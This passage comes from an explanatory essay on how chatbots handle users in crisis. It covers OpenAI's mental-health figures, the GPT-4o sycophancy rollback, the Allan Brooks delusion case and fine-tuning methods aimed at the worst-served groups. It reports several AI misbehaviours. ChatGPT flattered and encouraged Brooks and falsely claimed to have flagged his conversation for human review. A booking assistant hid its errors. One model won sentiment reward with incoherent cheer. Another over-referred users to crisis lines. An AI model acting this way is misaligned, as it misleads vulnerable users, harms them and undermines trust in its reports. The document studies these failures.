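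A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would still be 0.07% if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, but 52 times as high, or 3.6%, if they were different people each week. Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That range is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, since proneness is a lasting trait and most people who have it will show no signs in a given week.

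If the success rate on messages with signs of psychosis or mania rose by 65 percentage points, the average over all messages would rise by 0.0065 points.

### Why random samples and classifiers miss them

At a rate of 0.05%, a random sample of 10,000 messages contains about five with signs of suicidal thoughts. The same sample contains about one with signs of psychosis or mania, and has a 37% chance of containing none. A reasonably precise score requires about 96 cases, so someone would have to read about 192,000 random messages for suicidal thoughts and 960,000 for psychosis or mania.

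Companies use classifiers to search for relevant conversations. When such conversations are rare, a developer usually has to choose between high precision, where few of the flagged messages are false alarms, and high recall, where the classifier flags most of the real cases. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

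Suppose that 500 of a million messages express suicidal thoughts. The table compares two invented settings of a classifier.

| Setting | Real cases found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: flags 90% of real cases and 1% of the rest | 450 | 9,995 | 4% | 90% |
| Strict: flags 50% of real cases and 0.01% of the rest | 250 | 100 | 71% | 50% |

With the lenient setting, the developer can estimate the number of real cases by subtracting the expected false alarms from the 10,445 flags. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. It is 500 real cases at a rate of 1%, but about 1,060 at 0.95%. OpenAI likewise warns that small differences in measurement can change its prevalence figures significantly. It doesn't publish the precision or recall behind those figures.

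The strict setting avoids most false alarms, but the cases it misses are probably not typical. Both the classifier and the chatbot are more likely to miss a person who only hints at wanting to die than one who writes about it openly. If the company scores its chatbot only on flagged conversations, the score may therefore be too high.

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would start sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model. This rerouting can help only users whose distress the system detects.

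Precision can be poor even in the chat logs of people who reported psychological harm. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, had a language model search 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 such people. Two of the researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts (62%). They did not use this check to measure how many such messages the model missed.

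The 69 confirmed messages are about 0.02% of the total, less than half of OpenAI's 0.05% for all ChatGPT traffic. These 19 people are unlikely to have been at lower risk than the average user. OpenAI's figure includes implicit signs, whereas Moore and colleagues set a strict threshold, so the comparison mainly shows how much a prevalence figure depends on the definition.

### Before and after the October 2025 update

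OpenAI prepared the update with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated the model's replies, or gave general advice. It released the new version of GPT-5 on 3 October and compared it with the 15 August version. The first two rows of the table give the share of replies that automated graders judged to show the behaviour OpenAI wanted, in more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

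| Measure | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| August GPT-5, compliant replies | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| October GPT-5, compliant replies | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in non-compliant replies in live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad replies and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The 27% therefore doesn't mean that the August model failed nearly three-quarters of the users who showed signs of psychosis.

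OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how a company can miss such a weakness. OpenAI tested the August model for mental health and emotional reliance only after launch, because those tests didn't exist earlier. The model averaged 81% across the 11 older categories of disallowed content in the same set of tests, with a lowest score of 65%, but that average didn't include psychosis or mania.

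After the update, accuracy on SimpleQA, a general test of about 4,000 factual questions, fell from 46% to 44%. Chance could explain a drop this small, but someone judging the update by this test alone would have missed the large improvement for users in crisis.

OpenAI designed both the training and the test, using its own detailed guides to good and bad replies to teach the model and track its performance. If a guide is wrong about what helps a person with delusions, the model can learn the mistake and still score perfectly. The addendum also defines its scores as the share of replies without disallowed content, and its figures for mental health and emotional reliance match those in the table. A reply could therefore pass without giving much help, and giving too little help was the more common weakness in DistressBench.

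The choice of conversations favours the new model too, because OpenAI built the two new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If two models each failed on 10% of conversations, but never on the same ones, the first would score 0% and the second 100% on a test made only of the first model's failures, although they are equally good overall. The effect in the real test won't be that extreme, but it may explain part of the rise from 27% to 92%.

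The clinicians' ratings don't rely on the automated graders, and they show smaller improvements even though the comparison is with an older model. In August 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave non-ideal replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. If the October update then removed 65% of the remaining bad replies, the total fall since GPT-4o should be about 74% (1 − 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.74). The clinicians found a fall of 39% for the mental health conversations. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different sets of conversations, but the clinicians' figure is a reason to expect a smaller gain than the automated scores suggest.

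Disagreement among the clinicians may explain part of the difference. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. If every reply were truly either good or bad, and each clinician independently misjudged 15% of them, two clinicians would agree about 75% of the time. With that error rate, a fall in the true share of bad replies from 50% to 10% (an 80% reduction) would appear in their ratings as a fall from 50% to 22% (a 56% reduction). Some of the real disagreement probably reflects different views of good practice, which more data would not settle.

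The figures support the claim that targeted training greatly improved performance in these rare states, but they don't show that earlier fine-tuning had made it worse. The August model was apparently better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, and OpenAI gives no scores for GPT-5 before fine-tuning.

### Risk that builds over a conversation

Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025 also found GPT-5 safer. But Nina Vasan, who directs their lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

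OpenAI had already acknowledged a related weakness in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

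OpenAI claims that a chatbot's replies become less reliable in long conversations, beyond the increase in failures that would occur even at a constant error rate. The theory of compounding errors would predict this decline once a chatbot has replied badly.

By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update for cases where an ordinary-looking request is worrying only because of what the user wrote earlier. In long conversations of this kind about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. A score can rise by half only if it starts at two-thirds or below, so performance on these conversations had been far worse than 95%. This suggests that the earlier estimate didn't cover every kind of long conversation.

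In the update, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a conversation and added "safety summaries", which are short factual notes that carry earlier signs of danger from one conversation to the next. A separate model writes the notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises.

| Situation | Improvement: suicide and self-harm | Improvement: harm to others |
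|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't publish the scores behind these percentages. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave either 70% or 10% of replies unsafe. As in October, OpenAI used its own tests, which focused on difficult cases.

The company also compared replies to everyday chats with and without the summaries, to check whether they made ordinary conversations worse, and found no meaningful user preference. Calm users therefore lose nothing, but a developer who relied on ordinary ratings would have had no reason to add the summaries.

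Even a trial that included users in crisis would probably not have detected the benefit. Suppose users make 10,000 comparisons between an old and a new version, and five of them involve suicidal thoughts. If the new version wins all five and half of the rest, it wins 50.025% of all comparisons instead of 50%. The standard error is 0.5 points, 20 times the size of the effect. About 16 million comparisons would be needed for the effect to be twice the standard error. This example also assumes that people in crisis prefer the safer reply, and they may not.

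### An update that users preferred

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had done well in user trials and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before the release:

- Offline tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality among other things, generally looked good.
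- In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. The company looked at aggregate metrics such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.
- No test required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health.

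OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began the full rollback on 28 April.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the warnings somewhat differently from OpenAI, which writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Four employees said that users in the trial had been more likely to come back to it daily.

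The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The case resembles the experiments in which models learned to give harmful replies from simulated users' approval. OpenAI's account is unusually direct evidence about the cause because OpenAI trained the model, but the company changed several things at once and reports no experiment that separates their effects.

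Besides flattering users, the model encouraged anger and impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which OpenAI recognised as a possible mental health risk. The company noticed the problem quickly because the flattery reached everyone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe users who complained right away, including one who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", which the model said had potential. If the model had changed only with people in distress, other users would have had nothing to complain about.

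The rollback restored a version from March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept that version partly to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing each update only with the one before it can hide this kind of drift, since each change may seem small or even be popular.

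OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, points out that a single default can't match the preferences of 500 million weekly users. Letting people choose a personality would accommodate different tastes, but it wouldn't help someone whose preferred replies are harmful.

### Allan Brooks

In May 2025, after the rollback, a Canadian named Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in a delusion that ChatGPT encouraged. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, analysed the full transcript with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

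ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. It urged him to warn government agencies and encouraged him to build a tractor beam. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange ran to more than a million words over 300 hours, and that Brooks had no history of mental illness. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break out of the delusion.

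When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely told him that it had done so and that the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Like the booking assistant that learned to hide errors, ChatGPT reassured a distressed user about an action it hadn't taken.

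Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team and described severe psychological effects. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. After he objected, another generic message encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. That would have added one vote to a total made up mostly of ordinary complaints. He sent more details, including files of excerpts, and again got no specific response.

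OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released classifiers in March 2025 for studying emotional well-being in chats, and these could have detected the pattern. Adler later applied some of them to Brooks's conversations. In a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages, more than 85% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, according to the TechCrunch article *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Adler told Nolan that the signal was disconnected from the rest of OpenAI's safety process.

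That figure needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary conversations. If ChatGPT also agreed with calm users in most of its messages, an alarm based on agreement would have gone off for a large part of its traffic. A more useful alarm might combine agreement with conversation length and how extreme the user's claims become. Adler's result is a strong reason to test such an alarm, but it doesn't show how often the alarm would go off by mistake.

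OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the model's responses to people in distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI's investigations team at the time looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress in conversations.

### What cases can show

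The Brooks transcript is a single well-documented case, which is enough to prove that this failure can happen to someone with no history of mental illness and continue for weeks without the company noticing. It can't be used to estimate how often the failure happens, since journalists and researchers looked at Brooks because his experience was so extreme.

Finding more cases doesn't establish how common the harm is. Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported delusional spirals involving chatbots. A month later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Fifty cases among 800 million weekly users would be one in 16 million, but nobody knows how many cases never reached a reporter. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 doesn't measure how many people were harmed either, because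 many of those users would have had symptoms without ChatGPT, and many may have received good replies.

It is also hard to tell from a transcript how training contributed to a failure. ChatGPT's messages to Brooks would look similar whether it agreed with him because its training data contained few delusional users, because raters had rewarded agreement, or because its early replies led the conversation off course and later ones didn't correct it.

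Parts of the pattern recur in the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues examined. Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in response to 56% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to about 10%. The users had already reported harm, many of them were members of a support group, and Moore and colleagues say that the sample isn't representative.

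They also found that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply attached may both write more romantic messages and stay longer. Chat logs alone can't separate these explanations. The logs also include no unharmed heavy users for comparison, who might show some of the same patterns.

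Researchers can turn such records into a controlled test. *DelusionEval* (2026) takes 677 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, has current models write the next replies, and compares these with the original chatbot's. A language model judges whether each reply shows behaviours linked to the spirals, and current chatbots still show them. Because the histories are fixed, a developer could use them to score a model before and after fine-tuning. However, they include the old chatbot's replies, so the test measures how a model behaves in a spiral that another chatbot helped to create. A model that does badly on the test might have kept the conversation from reaching that point.

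## Trials of remedies for language models

A developer who finds that a model serves some users badly can change how much each training example counts, add new examples, or change what earns a reward. The remedies below differ in what the developer must know or have before starting. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the training on people's preferences described at the start.

| Remedy | What it changes | What the developer needs |
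|---|---|---|
| Group-robust preference optimisation | The weight of each group | A group label on every training example |
| MaxMin-RLHF | The reward models, and which group's reward counts | Several choices from each rater, and the number of groups |
| Risk-averse fine-tuning | Which outcomes count | Scores that are reliable for the worst outcomes |
| Therapy training with simulated patients | The users and the reward | A realistic simulator and a reliable judge |

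### Raising the weight of the worst group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted worst-group training to preference data. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. The loss on one pair is

loss = −log σ(β × h), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

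Here h measures how much training has favoured the preferred reply. It is the change in that reply's log-probability since the start of training, minus the corresponding change for the rejected reply. The constant β sets the scale.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a group in proportion to its size, then draw a pair from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(step size × loss × N/n), where N is the total number of pairs and n is the number in the group.
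3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model on this pair, multiplying the gradient by the group's new weight and by N/n.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pairs come from calm users and 100 from distressed users, both groups' weights start at 0.5, and β and the step size for the weights are both 0.1. The first draw is a distressed pair with h = −5, so its loss is 0.97. The update multiplies the weight for distressed users by e^(0.1 × 0.97 × 10), or about 2.65, raising it from 0.5 to 1.32. After rescaling, distressed users have a weight of 0.73 and calm users 0.27.

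Calm pairs come up nine times as often as distressed pairs, but each one changes the weights less. A calm pair with h = 10 has a loss of 0.31 and multiplies the calm weight by only 1.035. After ten typical draws, nine calm and one distressed, the distressed weight is 0.66. The factor N/n cancels the difference in group size, so only the difference in loss matters. If the losses stayed the same for 50 draws, the distressed weight would reach 0.96.

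The loss is an imperfect measure of which groups are worst served. At the start of training, h is zero for every pair, so every group has a loss of 0.69 regardless of how good the model's replies to it are. The weights then shift towards the groups whose preferences the model learns most slowly, which may not be the groups that get the worst replies.

In simulations with two groups, Ramesh and colleagues found that this method had only a small advantage over fixed weights when the groups differed in size alone, but a clear advantage when they also differed in preferences. They then fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on opinion questions that people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan had answered. A variant of the method raised accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. The researchers concede that the objective can lower average performance and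 that it offers no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

The method also adds the group's name to the prompt. That is easy when the group is a country, but an assistant would have to infer whether a user is distressed before it could add that label.

### Finding the groups from people's choices

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train several reward models and sort the raters among them without needing labels. Each rater is assigned to the reward model that best predicts their choices, each reward model then trains on its own raters' choices, and the two steps repeat until the assignments stop changing. In a test with 60 simulated raters of two kinds, the procedure sorted them all correctly after four rounds. Once the raters are sorted, reinforcement learning repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and trains the assistant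 to raise that reward.

A single reward model did badly when one kind of rater dominated the data. The table shows how often it predicted raters' choices correctly. The last column is calculated for a test with ten majority raters to every minority rater.

| Majority to minority in training | Majority | Minority | Average at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 67.1% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

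The model trained on the 10:1 mix has the higher average, but it predicts the minority's choices worse than chance. An assistant trained on its rewards would tend to learn the replies that the minority likes less.

Chakraborty and colleagues then compared trained assistants with the original 7-billion-parameter model. On one dataset, the MaxMin assistant won 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 60.0% by the minority's. An assistant trained with a single reward model on the 10:1 mix won 55.1% and 45.1%. But the clustering used equal numbers of both kinds of rater, so the fairer comparison is with the assistant whose single reward model was trained on the 1:1 mix, which won 56.0% and 52.0%. With only 50 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The minority result favoured MaxMin on all three datasets, so the direction of the effect is more certain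 than its size.

*MaxMin-RLHF* also proves that a single reward model must leave a gap for any group with distinctive enough preferences. The lower bound on this gap is proportional to ε(1 − share), where ε measures how distinctive the group is and share is its fraction of the population. Reducing the share from 10% to 1% raises 1 − share only from 0.90 to 0.99, so for groups that are already small, the bound depends much more on distinctiveness than on rarity.

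This approach works poorly for user states because it permanently assigns each person to one group, while their state changes. Sorting conversations instead of people would avoid this problem, but a single conversation seldom contains enough choices to sort it by. Training several reward models is also expensive, and *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

Both methods also use a group's own preferences as the standard for a good reply, which causes harm when susceptible users approve of bad advice.

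### Training on the worst outcomes

Risk-averse fine-tuning maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean reward of the worst fraction α of outcomes. It does not require labels or clusters. For example, if ten replies score 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 3 and 1, the mean is 6.6 and the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2, the mean of the two lowest scores.

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) had the model write batches of replies, scored them, and gradually narrowed training to the lowest-scoring ones. They started with whole batches because a model trained only on failures has little to learn from, then reduced the share to a final fraction, α. With 100 replies per batch and α = 0.2, training would end on the worst 20.

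The main task was to finish film reviews so that they sounded positive. On the most negative openings, a small GPT-2 model scored −2.61 before fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. The last two scores differ by about twice the standard error over three training runs. Chaudhary and colleagues also report better results over all openings, so in this task the worst cases did not improve at the expense of the rest. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of good text, rose slightly from 44.3 to 47.4.

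One of their examples raises a more serious concern. A review calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which earns a high sentiment score but doesn't fit the rest of the review. Rewarding an assistant for cheerful replies could similarly teach it to be cheerful with someone describing a crisis. Errors in scoring unusual inputs matter more when training concentrates on the lowest scores.

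In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model whose caution the developer can adjust after training by choosing α. They also trained separate models at fixed values of α, which show how much caution reduces performance. The table compares models trained on the worst 10% and the worst 90% of outcomes. Higher scores are better, and scores for different tasks are on different scales.

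| Task | Trained on worst 10%: worst 20% | Trained on worst 10%: worst 80% | Trained on worst 90%: worst 20% | Trained on worst 90%: worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Harmless answers | 8.48 | 9.14 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Non-toxic text | −0.105 | −0.086 | −0.292 | −0.094 |

Training on the worst 10% lowered the score for the worst 80% only on film reviews. The drop was 0.10, which could be chance because results varied so much between training runs. On the other two tasks, this training gave better scores in both columns. The adjustable model nearly matched the best fixed model at each setting. These results come from a model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

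Liu and colleagues' objective defines the worst outcomes separately for each prompt, so it reduces the occasional bad replies that worst-of-k scoring detects. It doesn't give more weight to a prompt where every reply is mediocre, so a model that is consistently weak with distressed users would gain little. Chaudhary and colleagues choose the lowest-scoring replies from a batch of different prompts, which favours hard prompts.

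### Average and worst scores in newer methods

Strict worst-group training can concentrate on one group and neglect the rest. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Multi-Task GRPO* when they trained a model on three kinds of puzzle with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at each prompt. Nearly all the weight went to whichever kind the model was doing worst on, then shifted when another fell behind. One kind got almost no weight for long periods.

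The new method changes GRPO in three ways. First, it weights each task by its reward rather than its loss, because the GRPO loss can be zero both when every attempt fails and when every attempt succeeds. Second, it adjusts the weights for whether a task is still improving, so a weak task that is catching up gets less extra weight than one that has stalled. Third, it fills each batch so that the prompts that give a training signal match the intended proportions. Without this change, if 85% of fragment prompts and 2% of calm ones gave no signal, a batch with 100 of each would contain about 15 useful fragment prompts and 98 useful calm ones.

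Accuracy on the worst task ended 16 to 28 points above ordinary GRPO and 6 points above DAPO, a stronger version of GRPO that already discards prompts with no training signal. Average accuracy stayed competitive.

In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) keep a running estimate of the loss on each source of training data. At each step, they add a bonus to the estimates for sources they haven't checked recently, then train on the source with the highest total. They give older losses less weight because the worst source changed 20 to 41 times per 1,000 steps on average, depending on the kind of training. The table compares this method with sampling the sources uniformly. The table's average gives every test the same weight.

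| Training and model | Uniform: worst | Uniform: average | Adaptive: worst | Adaptive: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.2% | 39.4% | 28.5% | 37.9% |
| Supervised, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 26.0% | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Preferences, Qwen 2.5 3B | 76.8% | 80.5% | 79.3% | 81.6% |
| Preferences, Llama 3.2 3B | 73.8% | 81.1% | 77.4% | 81.9% |
| Reinforcement, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 18.9% | 29.0% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
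| Reinforcement, GLM4 9B | 77.9% | 84.1% | 84.9% | 87.7% |

The worst score rose in all six settings, while the average rose in three and fell in three. The average in the first row covers only two tests, mathematics and following instructions, so the better score must have fallen from about 51.6% to 47.3%. That 4.3-point loss is larger than the drop in the average, and the weaker score rose by only 1.4 points. If the weaker skill made up 1% of real use, the average over users would fall by more than 4 points.

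In the last row, both scores rose. All the questions there tested common sense, so training on the weakest kind may have helped with the others. This fits the theory of conflicting gradients, which predicts that worst-group training lowers the average score most when the groups need different behaviour.

The groups in these experiments are tasks or data sources with known labels and plenty of examples. Other recent methods form groups without labels. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts by difficulty. According to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), GRPO gives too little weight to correct answers on hard prompts, which is a reason to treat those prompts differently. For an assistant, however, grouping by difficulty would put half-finished messages from confused users together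 with hard questions from calm ones. *STaR-DRO* (2026) gives more weight to groups that stay difficult over time, but keeps enough weight on moderately difficult groups for the model to continue learning from them.

A reported gain in the worst group can also appear without any real improvement. Suppose a model is 60% accurate in each of five groups, with 100 test cases per group. By chance, the lowest of the five measured scores will average about 54%. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest worst-group score, that score will average about 59%, so selection alone produces an apparent gain of about 5 points.

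*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) found problems with measuring worst-group gains when researchers optimised a model's prompts without changing its weights. On one set of online comments, the gain in the worst-group score was no larger than chance could produce. On a multilingual test, the model improved in Amharic, but another language then had the lowest score, so the worst-group score did not reflect the improvement. None of four gains for particular groups carried over to either of two other models. The paper recommends reporting the change in the group that was worst at the start, alongside the gain that selection alone would produce.

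### Therapy chatbots and simulated patients

Changing the weights can't add missing conversations or correct a bad reward. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) changed both the users and the reward. They trained small models to act as therapists for simulated patients and scored skill and safety separately.

The skill score comes from a scale that supervisors use to assess human therapists in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Two licensed practitioners rated 116 simulated sessions. The researchers kept nine of the scale's 11 skills, dropping two on which the practitioners agreed too little. The safety score counts four failures: giving medical opinions or recommending medication, not addressing a crisis, not addressing abuse, and not addressing trouble with daily functioning. The reward for a session is

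reward = weighted sum of the skill scores − a penalty for each safety failure.

A language model acted as the judge during training. Its skill ratings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners', and it matched their safety labels 99% of the time. The researchers expanded 106 patient profiles to 13,093 and trained the therapist model with GRPO. Each session had ten turns, five from each side.

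Clinicians then rated sessions without knowing which model had produced them. The table gives their ratings of a 4-billion-parameter model. Skill is scored from 0 to 1, and the other rows give the share of sessions with each failure.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average skill | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Medical opinion or medication | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Crisis not addressed | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Abuse not addressed | 0.2 | 0.2 |
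| Trouble with daily functioning not addressed | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average of the four failures | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The average failure rate nearly halved, but more than half of that fall came from daily functioning, and the rate of failure to address abuse did not improve. The test was small, using 20 patient profiles that the researchers had set aside. If each profile supplied one rated session, crises were missed in about six fewer sessions, a fall of roughly twice the standard error.

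The reward needs both its skill component and its safety penalty. As measured by the model judge, the average failure rate was 0.38 before training, 0.13 after training with the full reward, and 0.43 after training without the penalty. Training for skill alone therefore didn't make the model safer, and may have made it slightly less safe.

Before training, the judge and the clinicians found the same average failure rate. After training, the judge found a rate of 0.13 and the clinicians found 0.20. Training may have reduced the failures that the judge detects more than the ones it misses, although differences this small could be chance. Huang and colleagues were right to keep clinicians for the final test.

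All the users in these sessions were patients. The results support the claim that training on a kind of user missing from the earlier data can greatly improve a weak model, as changing the mix of customers did in the booking experiment. They don't show how the trained model would treat someone who only wanted to complain about work.

### Few examples and false alarms

Developers can also collect training cases from a model's observed failures. DAgger does this with an expert's corrections, and OpenAI's targeted retraining used clinicians' ideal replies and ratings. But recorded failures are usually few, and they reflect what went wrong with one model. Weighting them heavily makes this worse. When classifiers were trained on many repeats of a few rare examples, their performance on the worst group sometimes improved and then collapsed. Writing variations of each case helps only if they differ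 in ways that matter. The 13,093 patient profiles passed human evaluators' check for coherence and diversity, but all were derived from the same 106.

Training on a set of failures may also teach a model the wrong boundary. If every training conversation that mentions pills comes from someone at risk, the model can learn to respond to any mention of pills by suggesting a crisis line. To prevent this, a developer could pair each crisis message with an ordinary one that uses similar words, such as a question about taking antibiotics with food, and then test the model on each kind separately.

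The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm they do. In the earlier example of a classifier searching a million messages, the lenient setting found 200 more people with suicidal thoughts than the strict one but raised 9,895 more false alarms. The lenient setting is better only if missing such a person is at least 50 times as bad as a false alarm. That condition seems easy to meet if the assistant only adds a gentle question, but it is harder to meet if the assistant refuses to continue or alerts someone else. False alarms also do harm that a crisis test won't detect, as when emotional wording led a Llama model to refer users to crisis services instead of answering their medical questions.

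### Whether more data can finish the job

In *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) argue that fine-tuning and better prompts can reduce this kind of failure but not eliminate it. They call a reply model-typical if it is the kind the model tends to produce. A user is typical if they understand such replies as most people would. Psychiatric patients are more likely to understand them differently. Most people would read "Do everyone a favour, please" as a plea for help, but someone prone to paranoia might take it as an instruction to kill themselves.

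The main example is a patient with undertreated paranoid schizophrenia who writes, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?" Advice to call the police or hide would be sensible for most people who might send this message, but it can reinforce this patient's delusion. The patient may welcome the advice, so the problem would not show up in approval ratings.

Garcia and colleagues describe a patient who believes that aliens have chosen them for a mission. Recognising the delusion isn't enough to determine what to say. Playing along is generally harmful, but a psychiatrist might acknowledge how much the belief matters to the patient, challenge it, or steer the conversation elsewhere. Each of these can be right for some patients, and the choice depends partly on cues that don't appear in text.

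If the right reply depends on such details of the person and the moment, no fixed dataset will contain every combination. Worst-group training doesn't solve this, because a group score is an average. If a model scores 80 with 90% of distressed users and 20 with the other 10%, its score for the group is 74. *TPO* (2026) similarly points out that group DRO treats the distribution within each group as fixed and doesn't protect against shifts inside it.

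The argument combines two problems. First, a patient may write something unlike anything in the training data. More varied data can help with this, because models generalise to new cases. Second, two people may send exactly the same words and need different replies. If the model has only those words, it can't tell the two people apart, however much data it has trained on.

The best reply to Garcia and colleagues is that an assistant can respond well without identifying the exact case. It can ask what has happened, decline to judge whether the threat is real, or bring in a person. "What makes you think they're after you?" is a reasonable first response both to someone in real danger and to someone with a delusion, provided the assistant also says how to get immediate help. The developer then needs to teach a general habit rather than a separate answer for every patient.

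Training on an average may not teach the habit of asking. Suppose a wrong reply does 10 units of harm and asking a question does 1, because it delays help and may annoy the user. Treating the threat as real is wrong only for people with a delusion, so its average harm is 10 times their share of the senders. Asking does less harm on average only if that share is above 10%. If the share is 1%, asking is better only when a wrong reply does more than 100 times as much harm as a question. A developer who counts all failures equally would train the assistant to answer directly.

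Asking questions and handing over the conversation also have limits. A suspicious person may misread a question as easily as a statement. Garcia and colleagues focus mainly on settings where no psychiatrist is available, so there may be nobody to take over.

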